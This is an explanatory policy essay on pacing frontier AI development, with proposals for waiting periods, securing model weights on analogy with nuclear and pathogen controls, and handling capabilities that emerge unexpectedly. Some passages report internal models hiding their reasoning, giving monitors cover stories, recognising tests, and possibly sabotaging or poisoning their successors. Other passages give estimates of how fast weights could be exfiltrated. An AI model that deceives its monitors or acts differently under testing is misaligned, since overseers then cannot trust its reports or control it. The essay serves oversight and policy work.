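Two simulations include the effect on later models. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, assumes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that a wait of 60 to 90 days starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement. His median estimate is that this would delay the full automation of AI R&D by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence,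 meaning AI far more capable than people, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's model, so the two results are not independent, and Lifland stresses that his are highly uncertain.

In September, Amodei had written that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Gould and Bostock point out that his waiting period would add far less time than that. The six-week postponement of pretraining adds even less. Amodei called it "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In Lifland's simulation, it delays dangerous capabilities by two or three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. Both could be right, because a company that postpones a training run can lose much of its lead while its researchers keep improving their methods.

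None of these figures includes what a company learns while it waits. Two weeks of testing could reveal that a model sabotages code before the company uses it to build the next model. That benefit depends on how well the company tests.

### Is Anthropic doing too little on its own?

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) thinks the 14-day trial is hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the point where Anthropic can no longer stop its AI. Six waits of 14 days would then postpone disaster by 84 days. He calls this estimate optimistic because six generations may be far too many and because it assumes no progress during the waits. With the formula above and an s of 1.5, the six waits would add only 28 days.

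Häggström also objects that Amodei will not adopt the longer wait unless competitors do the same. He argues that a company on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its rivals do. Amodei replies that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and AI can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He also believes that a company can best raise its rivals' safety standards when it is in the lead. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that companies copy each other's good practices, but considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate and notes that a company can set an example from second place.

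The formula gives a rough estimate of how much of its lead a company would lose by acting alone. If Anthropic had a three-month lead and each new model made research 1.5 times as fast, a 90-day wait would use up the lead in three models, a 60-day wait in four or five, and a 14-day wait in about nineteen. Anthropic could therefore accept a longer wait for at least one model, and regulators would also learn more about how the rule works in practice. Waiting that long for every model would eventually use up the lead.

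Lifland favours the waiting period more than Häggström does. He considers it promising, and values even the 14-day trial as practice. But he thinks that 60 to 90 days is too short and that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. He would prefer to pause AI R&D as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown.

### Should the public get the model first?

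The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel supports the waiting period but wants the public to have access to the model during it. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) proposes that companies be barred from using a model to help build its successor until the public has had access to it for at least 90 days. Brinton (2026) had proposed a similar rule a week earlier in *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI R&D*. Under his rule, companies could use only publicly released models for internal R&D, but would not have to wait after release.

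Patel's version would often delay use much longer than Amodei's, because the 90 days start at release rather than at the end of training. If a company took 60 days to prepare a model for release, it could not use that model in AI R&D until 150 days after training ended. In the example above, researchers working at the old speed need 120 days to build the next model, so they would finish it before the wait ended.

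Both writers worry about the growing gap between the models that companies use and those the public can see. Brinton compared Anthropic's internal and public models from late February to late September 2026 on AECI, the company's index of benchmark scores, and found an average gap of about five points. Patel expects the gap to widen because preparing a model for release takes safeguards, legal work and extra training that don't speed up AI R&D, and a company racing towards superintelligence has less and less reason to do this work. He argues that compulsory release would help developers find and fix faults, show governments and the public what AI can do, and keep one company from quietly accumulating power.

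They share the premise that a model too dangerous for the public is also too dangerous for AI R&D. Patel argues that the problems a company must solve before release are a subset of those it must solve before letting a model build its successor. If the company's monitors cannot catch a model helping someone make a bioweapon, he writes, nobody should trust them to catch a model poisoning its successor's training data.

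This treats two different risks as one. A company may hold a model back because, among millions of users, a few would try to use it for an attack. Vetting can largely remove such people from a research staff of a few thousand. Select agent rules similarly let approved scientists study plague bacteria that would not be given to the public. A company may also hold a model back because the model itself deceives its users or evades controls. Vetting the staff does not reduce this second risk. The model may even be more dangerous inside the company because, unlike bacteria in a laboratory, it can help do the company's work and could have access to the training code.

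Companies currently seem to have both reasons for holding models back. Anthropic says that it paused general releases until its misuse classifiers improve, a reason that concerns misuse by outsiders. But Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports from more than two dozen sources that the newest internal models have been difficult or impossible to control in tests, and that some hide their reasoning or give monitors a cover story. Patel's argument is strong for these models, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills much the same: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

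Safe public use also does not show that a model is safe to use for AI R&D. The public may get a version with extra safeguards and few permissions, while researchers use one without those safeguards and with more permissions. Patel suggests that public models might refuse to do frontier AI research, so that foreign rivals could not use them for it. Ninety days of public use would then reveal little about how the model behaves when it does that research.

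Compulsory release would also give companies a reason to release a model before its safeguards were ready, since every day of preparation would delay their research. Patel would let them take as long as they need, but competition would push them to release sooner. A narrower rule would require a company to tell the regulator why it is holding a model back. If the company were worried about misuse by outsiders, it could use the model for internal research after the ordinary wait. If it could not control the model, the ban on using it for AI R&D would continue until it could.

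### Which models and which work would count?

In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complained in mid-November that nobody knew what slowing frontier AI development would mean in practice. A waiting period is more concrete than most ideas for doing so, but phrases like "significantly greater capabilities" leave room for evasion, because a company could improve a model in twenty small steps, none of them significant on its own.

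A design by annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, deals with this by comparing each new model with the last one that completed its wait. Twenty small steps would then count as one large one. The design works as follows:

1. During training, the developer regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model as it stands. It sends an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint that identifies those exact weights.
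2. The wait starts when the developer files the hash. The author suggests 10 days at first and possibly 90 later, because some problems, such as those involving large groups of agents or long tasks, take longer to find.
3. Until the wait ends, the developer may use the checkpoint only for safety testing. It may continue training the same weights.
4. In an emergency, the auditor may release one named checkpoint early to deal with a specific incident, and a public body then confirms or revokes the decision.

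A developer that wrongly claimed a model was exempt would face a penalty, and models below a minimum level of capability would be exempt altogether. The author considered also stopping further training during the wait, but decided against it because developers would save fewer checkpoints for testing, and better methods would accumulate, ready for use when training resumed.

The main proposals differ most in when a model may begin work on its successors:

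| Proposal | When the model may be used for AI R&D |
|---|---|
| Brinton | On public release |
| Anthropic's trial | 14 days after training |
| annawang | 10 days after filing the hash, possibly rising to 90 |
| Amodei's proposed law | 60 to 90 days after training, possibly longer later |
| Patel | 90 days after public release |
| Lifland and colleagues | About nine months after training |

The last row comes from *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, August 2026). They want a long gap partly because it would delay the point at which the models doing AI research could sabotage it or shape their successors to serve the models' own ends.

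Anthropic's trial depends on telling capability research from safety research, and much work is both. If a safety team asks the new model to fix a slow piece of training code, the fix also helps whoever trains the next model. annawang proposes barring everything except safety testing, which leaves fewer borderline cases but takes the newest model away from most safety researchers. A related rule would reserve a share of computing power for safety. Lifland and colleagues suggest requiring companies to publish nearly all the code and results from that share. A company would gain little by disguising capability research as safety work if its rivals could read the results. The same publication requirement could apply to safety work done with a new model during its wait.

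Embedded evaluators could look for violations in the developer's usage records. A frontier model runs on computers that the developer controls or rents, so the developer can record which staff and programs used it, and evaluators can use the hash to confirm which model it was. They would have more trouble detecting indirect help, such as a researcher asking the new model a general question and applying the answer to the next training run. But a few such questions would speed up research far less than thousands of agents working around the clock, which would be hard to hide from someone with access to the records. An imperfectly enforced wait could therefore still prevent most of the acceleration.

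### What if other countries do not wait?

A federal law would stop US companies from overtaking a rival that waits, but it would not bind companies in China. According to Parekh, Amodei says the US lead over China is rarely more than six to twelve months. Gould and Bostock's 126-day delay would use up between a third and two thirds of that lead if Chinese companies kept their present pace.

Lifland and colleagues argue that slowing frontier development in the United States would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced methods and weights to steal. Compulsory public release would partly undo this by giving those companies earlier access to the newest models' outputs. Amodei also wants tighter export controls, and he and Mowshowitz both think the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of a lead to take reasonable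 precautions.

These replies make a good case for a wait of 60 to 90 days, but a much weaker one for the years of delay that Lifland thinks necessary, because no estimate of the US lead is nearly that long. He therefore wants an agreement with China. Each country would then need a way to check how the other's companies use their newest models, and a model used inside a foreign data centre is much harder to observe than one on public sale.

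## Can a model be guarded like a pathogen or plutonium if it can be copied?

A waiting period binds only the company that trained the model. Someone who steals the weights on the first day of a 90-day wait can use them as soon as they have enough computers. People who guard hazardous materials worry about theft too, but they can often tell when something is missing, most precisely at nuclear sites.

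### How a nuclear site notices a theft

US sites that hold plutonium or enriched uranium must account for it in much the same way as a shop accounts for its stock. *Nuclear Material Control and Accounting*, by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), gives the formula:

inventory difference = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

The part in brackets is the amount the site should have, and the closing stock is the amount staff measure. A positive difference means some material is missing.

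Suppose a plant starts with 50 kilograms of plutonium, receives 20 and ships 15. It should have 55 kilograms left, but staff measure 54.7, a difference of 300 grams. The cause could be theft, inaccurate instruments, bookkeeping mistakes or material stuck inside equipment. The plant calculates a standard error, the typical difference that measurement error alone would produce. For the most sensitive materials, the NRC requires an investigation when the difference exceeds both three standard errors and 200 grams of plutonium. If this plant's standard error is 80 grams, three standard errors are 240 grams, so the plant must investigate. If a very large difference remains unexplained, a site may have to shut down, clean out its equipment and measure everything again.

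A thief who took only 100 grams might escape notice. The NRC warns that even a difference of zero does not prove that nothing was stolen, so sites also rely on guards, information security and continuous monitoring. Record-keeping can also fail. Government Executive's *IG: Energy cannot account for nuclear materials at 15 locations* (2009) describes an audit by the Department of Energy's inspector general, who had found similar problems eight years earlier. He wrote that if an incident occurred at one of those sites, the department might be unable to identify the type and quantity of material affected.

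### Why copying leaves no shortfall

Nuclear accounting works because any material a thief takes is missing from the owner's stock. But a thief can copy all of a model's weights without removing any from the owner. A company could keep a register of the copies it makes and deletes, but the register would not include the copy on the thief's computer, so it would still balance after the theft.

The company has to detect the act of copying, for example through a record that someone opened the file or an unusual amount of outgoing data, because a later stocktake will not reveal copying that nobody noticed at the time. An intruder with enough control over the system may be able to erase such records, unless the company keeps them on a separate system.

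Recovery of a stolen model is also less certain. Police who recover stolen plutonium can weigh it to check whether any is still missing, but if they seize a drive containing stolen weights, they cannot tell whether the thief made another copy first.

Someone who steals a model file can run as many copies of the model at once as their computers can hold, whereas enough plutonium for one bomb makes only one bomb. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes and would fit in the memory of ten AI chips with 200 gigabytes each. A thief with 1,000 such chips could therefore hold 100 copies, each able to work on several tasks at a time. Limits on who can buy or rent chips still restrict how much a thief can do with the file after stealing it.

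### Pathogens and secrets can be copied too

Regulators already face part of this problem with pathogens. The US National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) points out that one microorganism is enough to start a new culture. A thief could take an undetectable amount from a vial and grow a large volume within hours or a day, without changing the number of vials in the freezer. The report's committee concluded that counting vials gave "a false sense of security". It recommended that laboratories record which agents they have, where they keep them, who has access and when, and what the agents are for. It kept the requirement to record amounts for toxins, which do not multiply.

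The government adopted only some of this approach. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Guidance on the Inventory of Select Agents and Toxins* (2022), laboratories must keep inventory records of pathogens in long-term storage but not of working stock, such as a culture in an ongoing experiment. For toxins, they must update the recorded quantity in each vial after every use. Anyone with access to either kind of pathogen stock needs an approved security risk assessment. Inspectors still count vials, and under the program's supplementary guidance they may have sealed containers opened to check each one. Such a count can reveal a missing vial but cannot rule out the theft of a few cells.

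Secret technical knowledge is even easier to copy. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist cleared to work at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union details of the American plutonium bomb in 1945. An inventory of the laboratory's materials would not have revealed the leak. Fuchs confessed in January 1950, five months after the Soviet Union tested a close copy of the bomb. In the 1970s, A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from his workplace in the Netherlands to Pakistan, and his network later sold nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Investigators eventually found digital bomb designs on computers belonging to Swiss members of the network, but could not be sure who else had copies.

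Governments protect knowledge that can be copied by restricting who may see it and share it. US law treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produces it, and only people with clearance and a need to know may see it. Export rules cover less sensitive technology. If a company in California shows controlled technical data to a foreign employee, the rules can treat this as an export to the employee's country. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but in May it announced it was withdrawing the rule.

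Copying is an old problem, and the rules for protecting secrets are a better guide to it than the rules for tracking nuclear material. But a stolen bomb design is only a set of instructions. After stealing the American design, the Soviet Union still had to produce plutonium, which took reactors, chemical plants and several years. Stolen model weights work as soon as someone loads them onto suitable computers, which are much easier to get than plutonium. A company also cannot lock its weights in a safe, because its servers need them whenever anyone uses the model.

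### How long would it take to steal a model?

The size of the file helps the owner because a larger file takes longer to steal. Two terabytes take about 4.4 hours to transfer over a connection of 1 gigabit per second. If the company caps outgoing data at 10 gigabytes a day, the same transfer takes 200 days. The cap gives the company months to notice the theft, though it does not prevent it.

The advantage shrinks with the file. A thief might compress each weight from two bytes to half a byte, at some cost to the model's quality, or steal something smaller:

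| What the thief copies | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 gigabytes a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trillion weights at two bytes each | 2 terabytes | 4.4 hours | 200 days |
| The same weights, compressed to half a byte each | 500 gigabytes | 1.1 hours | 50 days |
| A smaller model with 20 billion weights at two bytes each | 40 gigabytes | 5 minutes | 4 days |
| Training code and research notes | 1 gigabyte | 8 seconds | Less than a day |

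A cap must also apply to the combined data sent over every route out of the protected computers. If each of 20 connections had its own allowance of 10 gigabytes, the full model could leave in ten days.

Caps on the data leaving a company are easier to impose before a model's release. Suppose a company sells access to a model that produces a trillion tokens (text fragments of about four bytes each) a day. The company then has to send out 4 terabytes a day, twice the size of the model's weights, and a thief could try to hide the weights in that traffic. Internal use before release is safer in this respect because most of the model's output can stay inside the company.

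Anthropic already limits outgoing data. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on the security of internal models, notes that the company enforces these limits through the network, while a stricter standard would require enforcing them through the hardware. An intruder who gains control of the network might be able to lift the existing limits. Physical limits on the equipment are harder to change remotely.

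Even a perfect cap on network traffic leaves other ways to steal or misuse a model. An employee could copy the weights to a pocket-sized 2-terabyte drive and walk out. Someone could also misuse a model on the company's own computers without taking the weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors exploited a flaw to get a key that let them send requests to Anthropic's models. One of these models, Mythos Preview, ran for about two weeks without the filters that block dangerous biological requests. Anthropic closed the route on the day it received a tip-off, but by then the route had been open for several weeks. Nobody took any weights, so a cap on outgoing data would not have stopped the contractors.

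Rivals can also copy some of a model's abilities by distillation, collecting its answers and training another model on them. US security agencies warned in September 2026 that Chinese companies were doing this systematically (Townsend, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, 2026). The agencies counted six such companies, whose targets included Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok (eSecurity Planet, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, 2026). The answers are small compared with the weights, and collecting them looks much like ordinary use. But distillation requires access to the model, so outsiders have little chance to distil one that only staff can use.

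### Vetting the staff

Background checks work in much the same way for people who handle bacteria and people who handle model weights. As of September 2009, the US government had cleared 13,609 people at 388 organisations to work with select agents, so such checks can cover a workforce larger than a frontier developer's research staff. The government checks applicants against criminal, immigration and terrorism databases. An AI company cannot search all of these itself, so a similar scheme would need the government's help.

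Screening is less useful when dangerous people are rare. Suppose one in 10,000 applicants is a threat, and a test identifies 90% of threats but also fails 5% of everyone else. Among 10,000 applicants, the test would fail about 500 innocent people and still have a one in ten chance of missing the dangerous one. The National Research Council committee found no single test that could reliably screen out every potential terrorist, and it rejected polygraphs for this purpose.

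The committee put more weight on what happens after hiring. Insiders who cause harm often show warning signs first, and colleagues are more likely to notice and report these if they have had training and can report safely. The committee was writing in the aftermath of one such case, the 2001 anthrax letter attacks, which the FBI had attributed in 2008 to a researcher at an Army laboratory.

These methods would help an AI company for the same reasons, but they apply only to people. *Closing the AI Security Gap* warns that an internal model might itself become an insider threat. Employers can check a person's record and watch for changes in behaviour over years, but a new model has no record, and many copies of it may start work on the same day.

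### Requiring two people

The US military does not let anyone be alone with a nuclear weapon. Two authorised people must be present, and each must know enough to recognise when the other does something wrong. Laboratories sometimes have a similar-sounding rule that "no one works alone", but its purpose is to ensure that someone can call for help after an accident. The National Research Council committee expected this rule to bring only indirect security benefits.

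The military version carries over well to model weights. Software can refuse to let an engineer copy the raw file until a colleague approves the request. A thief then has to recruit two employees or take over two accounts. Anthropic introduced such a rule for access to its weights in May 2025, when it adopted a stricter security standard for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) presents the standard as a precaution, which the company took because it expected future models to be more likely to require it.

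Servers load the weights too often for anyone to approve each load, so the company has to separate permission to use a model from permission to read the file containing its weights. Most staff need only permission to use the model. Approvals also become a formality if engineers receive more requests than they can examine.

AI agents complicate the rule because some of the AI R&D work that Claude now leads at Anthropic may require access to weights. If one copy of a model makes the request and another approves it, the two could share a fault or an unintended goal. At least one of the two approvers should therefore be a person, even if this slows the work.

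### How well do developers guard their weights?

In 2024 RAND, a US research institute, published a scale of five security levels for model weights, based on the attackers that each level can probably stop:

| Level | Attackers it can probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Cybercrime gangs and insiders |
| 4 | Leading state-level hackers in most of their standard operations |
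| 5 | The most capable state-level hackers in most of their top-priority operations |

RAND judged at the time that no company could yet reach level 5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

Two people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were still at level 3 or just below it. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said they were "not even fully" at level 3, well below what they would need against China. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the newspaper's findings.

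That objection casts doubt on the exact level but not on the main conclusion, because Anthropic's own account is similar. In its August risk report, the company said its security was not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. It excluded sophisticated insiders, and states that combine several previously unknown software flaws, from the scope of its safeguards, and said no other frontier developer could stop them either. Excluding sophisticated insiders contrasts sharply with the select agent rules, which treat trusted staff as one of the main risks.

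CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reports that three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, used Claude to break into OpenAI's systems. Breaking into a company's systems doesn't necessarily give access to its model weights, which may have further protection. But the case suggests that AI is making skilled attacks easier for groups with few resources, so a company could become less secure even if its defenses stay the same.

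Moving every model to level 4 would be expensive and slow researchers down. *Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes starting with internal models that pose more risk than the best public one. These include helpful-only models and models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so they can study the result. The select agent rules similarly reserve their strictest requirements for the most dangerous agents. Each AI company would first have to list the models it uses in-house and assess what each can do and which systems it can reach. This resembles the National Research Council's advice on pathogens, since the list records what the company has and who can use it, not how many copies exist.

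Fewer people need the riskiest models, so the proposal's extra precautions would disrupt less work. The proposal is harder to apply to the newest general-purpose model, which may be both the most dangerous and the one all the researchers want.

### When should the duty to protect weights begin?

A laboratory must have its security in place before the first pathogen sample arrives. The AI equivalent is to secure the computers before training starts. The weights are close to random numbers on the first day of training, but they become worth stealing well before the company finishes the model. A security duty that begins at release, or even at first internal use, would not cover this period.

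Some companies accept that security for certain models should start during development. OpenAI's safety framework requires extra security at that stage if a model has reached, or the company expects it to reach, a "Critical" level of dangerous capability. *Closing the AI Security Gap* criticises the policy as vague about the extra measures. It also notes that some internal models might never go through the tests that would reveal such a capability.

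The law only partly covers this period. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights against unauthorised transfer by insiders or outsiders, but it sets no minimum level of security. It counts weight theft as a critical safety incident only if death or injury results. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026), SB 53 requires developers to report such incidents within 15 days, New York's RAISE Act sets a limit of 72 hours, and neither law provides for independent verification. In the European Union, the duty to report serious incidents applies throughout a model's life, but a federal bill introduced in the US in 2025 would be enforced only for models released outside the company.

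The condition in California's definition undermines early warning. A thief needs hours to copy a model and perhaps months to do harm with it, and a warning would be most useful during those months. Nobody can recall the stolen file, but other developers could fix the flaw that the thief used, and governments could watch for unusual purchases of computing power. Anthropic (2026) proposed a better definition in its June policy framework, which counts any unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident. The framework's definition of catastrophic risk also includes the risk from storing a model, so it could cover a model that nobody is using.

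The same proposal, summarised in Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would require developers to secure their whole development environment against internal and external threats and to test their defences regularly. They would publish only a general description of their security, since a detailed one would help attackers, and give a government agency the details on request. METR accepts that transparency can conflict with security, and that even keeping a model's existence secret offers some protection. Laboratories that handle select agents likewise show their security plans to officials but not to the public.

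Like the state laws, Anthropic's proposal does not specify which attackers a company must be able to stop. The select agent rules are more concrete because they require barriers and response times. A comparable rule for AI could tie RAND's security levels to the danger of the model, so that a company would need level 4 before training a model that could help build biological weapons. The company would then have to predict the model's abilities before training it.

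## How can a hazard be regulated before anyone knows it exists?

Developers cannot yet reliably predict which hazardous capabilities a model will have. A laboratory that applies to study plague knows the hazard in advance, but a developer may train a model to write better software and discover afterwards that it can also break into other people's computers.

### A skill that came with better programming

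Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The model can find unknown flaws in widely used software and write exploits, programs that use a flaw to crash a computer or take it over. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic did not explicitly train it to do this and that the ability emerged from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

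Mythos Preview was much better at exploiting software flaws than the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's researchers had asked Opus 4.6 to turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. They also ran the models on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst crash each could cause on a five-step scale. Opus 4.6 reached the third step once but no higher. Mythos Preview reached the fifth step, complete control of what the program does, on ten fully patched targets. Engineers with no security training asked it to find a way into a system overnight and had a working exploit by morning.

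Learning to program teaches much of what an attacker needs to know. As Carlini and colleagues point out, the improvements that help the model repair flaws also help it exploit them. Anthropic could not easily have kept the first skill without the second.

Outside testers also found that Mythos Preview was a real advance. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gathered about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and called the model a major advance in writing exploits. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found that it could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginners' tasks. But AISI had tracked these skills since 2023 and described the model as a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. This is a fairly easy case because people were looking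 for the hazard. A dangerous skill that nobody had thought to test for might go unnoticed much longer.

Anthropic's own rules did not require it to hold back Mythos Preview. The model's *System Card* (2026) states that the decision against general release did not stem from the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Under that policy, Anthropic assessed the risks from chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models (those that pursue goals their developer did not intend) and automated research, and concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. It restricted the release largely because of the model's hacking skills, which were not among the areas assessed under the policy.

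Outsiders learned of the change late. In March, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. That was true of Opus 4.6, but its staff had been using an early version of Mythos Preview since 24 February, six weeks before the company announced it.

### Mousepox and Castle Bravo

Researchers in older fields have also misjudged what they were making. In 2001 a team in Canberra published an experiment on mousepox, a virus that infects mice but not people. They wanted to control mouse plagues with a virus that would make mice infertile, and they added a gene they expected to strengthen the immune response. The altered virus suppressed part of that response instead. It killed mice from a strain that normally resists mousepox, along with about half of the vaccinated mice. Because smallpox is a related virus, the paper raised fears that someone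 could use the same idea to defeat the smallpox vaccine.

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers predicted a yield of about 6 megatons, but it produced 15. They had assumed that the more common form of lithium in the fuel would contribute almost nothing, but it reacted and added greatly to the explosion. Fallout reached inhabited atolls and a Japanese fishing boat outside the announced danger zone. All 23 crew members fell ill, and one died.

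The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb knew the kind of danger they faced but underestimated the bomb's yield by a factor of 2.5. The mousepox team expected a harmless tool for pest control and produced a deadlier virus. Mythos Preview is closer to Castle Bravo, since developers already knew that models could help hackers but were unsure how much.

Each of the older surprises came from a single experiment with a stated purpose, so a reviewer could have asked what else that experiment might do. Training a general-purpose model changes more skills at once than anyone can list. The older results were also hard to overlook, whereas a model's ability to write exploits isn't visible until someone asks it to write one.

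### What biologists must do about unexpected results

US policy on dual-use research, which is legitimate research whose results could also do harm, covers both results that experts expect and results that surprise them. The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) required review of work that scientists "reasonably anticipated" would have certain outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible. Experts in the field did not have to be confident that an outcome would occur, only to expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood". This standard excluded outcomes they considered possible but highly unlikely. If a project turned out to fall under the policy after it had started, the lead researcher had to halt the work, tell the funder and the institution, and arrange a review.

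Much of that policy applied only to listed pathogens and toxins. In July 2026 the government replaced it with the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which covers any biological agent and defines the danger by outcome. It names seven outcomes, including resistance to treatment, a wider range of hosts and disruption of a vaccine's protection. Federal money may not fund research that seeks or achieves one of these outcomes, or runs a substantial risk of doing so, if the consequences for society could be severe. If such an outcome is only possible, an independent body must review the project first, within 90 days if practicable. The new policy keeps the old definition of "reasonably anticipated" almost word for word, but uses it to decide whether research "has the potential" for a given outcome.

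The 2026 policy is stricter about unexpected results. A researcher whose work may have crossed the policy's threshold must stop immediately and notify the funder within 24 hours. Anyone who fails to recognise and report such a result may lose current funding and be barred from new funding for up to five years. Because ignorance is no defence, researchers have a reason to look for these results.

Parts of the new system do not exist yet. Funding agencies have until mid-January 2027 to finish their guidance. The National Institutes of Health, a major funder of medical research, has yet to set its own requirements, and its *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* keeps suspended projects on hold until then.

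A rule based on the select agent list would have missed the mousepox experiment, because mousepox is not on the list. A rule based on outcomes would at least prompt reviewers to consider the experiment, because the virus overcame vaccination. The rule would cover it only if the consequences could be severe, but the 2026 policy makes this more likely by counting dangerous information as a possible harm. It is less clear whether reviewers would have foreseen the result. Two Canberra immunologists argued in 2001 that it could have been predicted from earlier work, but the team had not predicted it, so the answer might have depended on which experts the reviewers asked.

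Governments could copy the outcome-based approach for AI. A rule might require a developer to stop and report within 24 hours if any model takes over fully patched software without human help, whatever the model's size or purpose. The rule would cover only outcomes that someone has thought to name. It would also need a different penalty, because the biology policy works mainly through federal grants. Private laboratories without federal funds are only "strongly encouraged" to follow that policy, and frontier developers rely mostly on private money.

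### Why tests reveal less than they do in chemistry

Chemists can miss hazards too. Thalidomide was on sale for about four years before doctors connected it with birth defects. But a chemical stays the same after a test, and a second laboratory that gives the same dose can expect much the same result, whereas the result of an AI test depends heavily on how hard the testers try.

Anthropic ran Mythos Preview a thousand times to search for flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, at a total cost of under $20,000. The most serious flaw it found was 27 years old and would let an attacker crash any machine that accepted the right kind of connection. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

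If a model succeeds in a fraction p of its attempts, the chance of seeing at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose a model can find a particular flaw once in every 1,000 attempts. A tester who makes 100 attempts has less than a 10% chance of seeing it succeed. An attacker who makes 3,000 attempts has a 95% chance, at a total cost of $60,000 if each attempt costs about $20. The tester could honestly report that the model had failed every time, when more attempts might have shown that it can find the flaw.

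Testers may also examine a different version from the one staff use. Anthropic saves snapshots of a model during training, and most results in the *System Card* come from the last one, but the company's staff started with an early version. Older benchmarks also help little, because Mythos Preview scored close to the maximum on most of those Anthropic used to test hacking skills. The researchers turned to undiscovered flaws partly for this reason and partly because a model cannot have memorised a flaw that nobody has published.

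A model may also behave better when it detects signs of a test, so testers cannot assume that it will behave as well in ordinary work.

Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect official emissions tests and pollute less during them. Researchers exposed the difference by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments, and the European Union later added road tests to its requirements. The equivalent for AI is to monitor what models do in real work inside the company, but this is getting harder. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, based on tests of models before their release. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the deceptive software deliberately, and investigators could look for it in the code, whereas a model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending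 it. Its output may not show that it has recognised one. Anthropic therefore also looked for signs of test recognition in Mythos Preview's internal activity, and tried suppressing those signals.

### Assessing a model that keeps changing

Even a perfect test would go out of date once the model changed. Kwon and Casper argue that assessment at a single point in time suits products that stay the same between versions. A company that sells a model has a reason to keep it stable, because customers dislike software that changes every day. It has much less reason to do this when only its own staff use the model. Researchers can retrain that model on the company's code, connect it to new tools or combine it with other models. They can also make several variants of one assessed model that then develop separately.

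Kwon and Casper give the example of a system assessed in January. Staff adjust it every day in February, and by March its abilities may be substantially different, although no single change looked important enough to report. If each of 20 changes raised its success rate on some task by 5%, the final rate would be more than 2.6 times the original. This would happen even if research moved at a constant pace. If research accelerates, any fixed interval between reviews becomes even less adequate.

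The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show how they comply with the EU's AI Act, tries to link reviews to such changes. Kwon and Casper write that the Code calls for evaluations throughout a model's life, at set thresholds of training compute, computing power used to run the model, and affordances, meaning the tools and permissions it has. A company must also update its report on a model when the model's capabilities change materially, for instance after it gains new tools. This duty applies when the company has reasonable grounds to believe its earlier safety case has been "materially undermined".

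These triggers suit AI better than a fixed date, because extra tools or running time can make the same weights much more capable. Their weakness is that the company decides what is material. California and New York also leave companies to define which changes require new disclosures, though both states mandate a quarterly summary of the risks from internal use.

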